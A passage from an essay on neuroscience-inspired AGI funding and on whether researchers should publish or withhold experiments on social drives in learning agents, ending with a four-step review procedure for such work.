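Astera's project is one of several. Astera (2025) committed at least $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) announced over $1 billion for AGI research over the coming decade. George came from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on agents with memory and planning. The problems listed in Astera's *Neuro-AI* include how an agent can keep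 adapting to a changing environment. According to the same page, Astera's teams are under no pressure to publish, although the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reports that George plans to expand the lab to 30 researchers this year and share its findings publicly.

Flourish, a start-up backed by Jeff Bezos, raised $500 million in June 2026 at a $2.5 billion valuation. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), the company is mapping real neurons to look for the brain's "core algorithm", and wants a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts. It has not yet shown a system that matches its ambitions, and a single core algorithm may not exist. *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* adds that the company also hopes to solve continual learning.

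Other companies want human-like learning without necessarily copying neurons. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build systems that need far less data. The company estimates that current models need 100,000 to a million times more data than people do to learn. Core Automation, founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion to build models that learn continuously from experience.

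None of these announcements mentions a plan for social drives, though a short announcement could easily leave one out. They describe work on learning, memory and efficiency, which fits Byrnes's complaint about where researchers put their effort.

For comparison, Metoyer's whole search for drives cost about $29 in computing. Flourish's funding round would pay for it 17 million times.

### Would withholding do any good?

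Figures like these are the best argument for publishing freely. If well-funded laboratories are already looking for better learning algorithms, a gridworld result from a few volunteers will hardly affect when those laboratories succeed. Secrecy also harms safety, because outsiders can't check an unpublished drive for mistakes. More than half of the designers in Booth and colleagues' study submitted a faulty reward function, and such faults are easier to find in public code.

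One researcher, formerly at the AI company Conjecture, would therefore keep an idea secret only if it met four conditions. It would have to advance capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, work on real systems at scale, be unfamiliar to the field, and help capabilities without helping safety in particular. No experiment described so far would come close to meeting all four.

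Byrnes objects to requiring proof at scale. He compares today's AI systems to aeroplanes and AGI to an unbuilt rocket. An early rocket can't compete with an aeroplane, and rocket fuel doesn't help an aeroplane fly, but inventing the fuel is still progress towards a rocket. He worries most about theoretical neuroscientists whose models don't yet do anything impressive. An algorithm that looks mediocre in a gridworld might similarly be an important missing part of AGI.

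The harm from publishing an algorithm early depends on when the other missing algorithms would be found. Suppose that AGI needs five new algorithms, and that other groups would find the first four by 2032 and the last in 2040. Publishing one of the first four in 2027 wouldn't bring AGI forward unless it helped people find the others. Publishing the last one in 2027 would bring AGI forward from 2040 to 2032. Nobody knows which algorithm would be found last, so a researcher can't assume that publishing early is harmless.

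The investment also makes a leak more dangerous in one respect, because Flourish can afford to train a better planner at scale, while a small group that discovered one could not. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* predicts that companies of this kind will eagerly adopt any easier way of learning how the brain works. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else will do the research anyway, since a determined outsider might succeed at something most people don't believe in. However, it reports the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. It attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress, but this could also mean that the danger is smaller than it claims.

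The case for publishing most drive tests seems stronger than the case for withholding them. They use learners that anyone can download, and they add knowledge about drives, which few people study and many designers get wrong. The case for withholding is strong only when a test requires a new learning algorithm, which is the kind of result the funded companies are looking for.

### A procedure for deciding

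Experimenters should make this decision before they start building. Once an algorithm exists, several people know how it works, and some of them will eventually take other jobs. Four steps would cover most cases:

1. Write down the question and use the least capable agent that could answer it. Some questions need only a script.
2. Use a published learning algorithm, unmodified if possible. If every published one fails, find out why before inventing another.
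3. Keep the drive and the learner in separate programs, so that it is possible to release one without the other. Release the drive, its detectors, the environment and the failures by default.
4. Ask outsiders to review the plan before building anything new, and the results before publication. At least one reviewer should understand learning algorithms, and none should work for an organisation that could profit from the answer.

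The third step protects the learner because it is the most generally useful part. Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into two parts and works on reverse-engineering the cortex, has argued that a cortex has no goals of its own and so can't be dangerous. Byrnes replies in *Two subsystems* that nobody plans to leave it without goals. Someone will attach a reward function to it, he says, and the danger depends on which one. Removing the drives from a powerful learner before releasing it would therefore not make the release safe.

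In the Craftax-Coop sympathy test, a forager can feed a character that cannot repay it. The game and the IPPO learner are both public, so the test needs no new algorithm. A reviewer should ask for one extra comparison of how well agents with and without the drive learn an unrelated task. If agents with the drive do much better, it is acting partly as a category A drive and needs closer review. Otherwise, the experimenter should publish everything, including the random seeds and failed runs.

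A study of how planners revise their concepts is harder. Suppose the question is whether an agent with a sympathy drive keeps feeding puppets after it learns what they are. An experimenter could answer part of this at almost no risk by giving a planner a handwritten world model, adding the fact that puppets don't eat, and checking whether the agent's plans change. But this wouldn't show whether an agent that forms its own concepts would distinguish puppets from things that do eat, so the next attempt should use a published model-based learner.

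Suppose this fails too, because the learner never forms separate concepts of puppets and companions, and the experimenter thinks a new planning algorithm would let it form them. The reviewers should then ask whether they would still want the algorithm to exist if it leaked. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expresses doubt that any project can keep such work contained for long. If they wouldn't, the experimenter shouldn't build it, even though that leaves the question about puppets unanswered for now.

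If the answer is yes, the experimenter can build the planner and withhold its code and training details. The paper would describe the drive, the environment and the difference between agents with and without sympathy, but not how quickly the planner learned. It would still reveal that such a planner is possible. Other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment, so reviewers should be able to run the private code with drives and puppets they choose. If another group later publishes an equally good planner, the experimenter can repeat the study with that planner and release the whole study.
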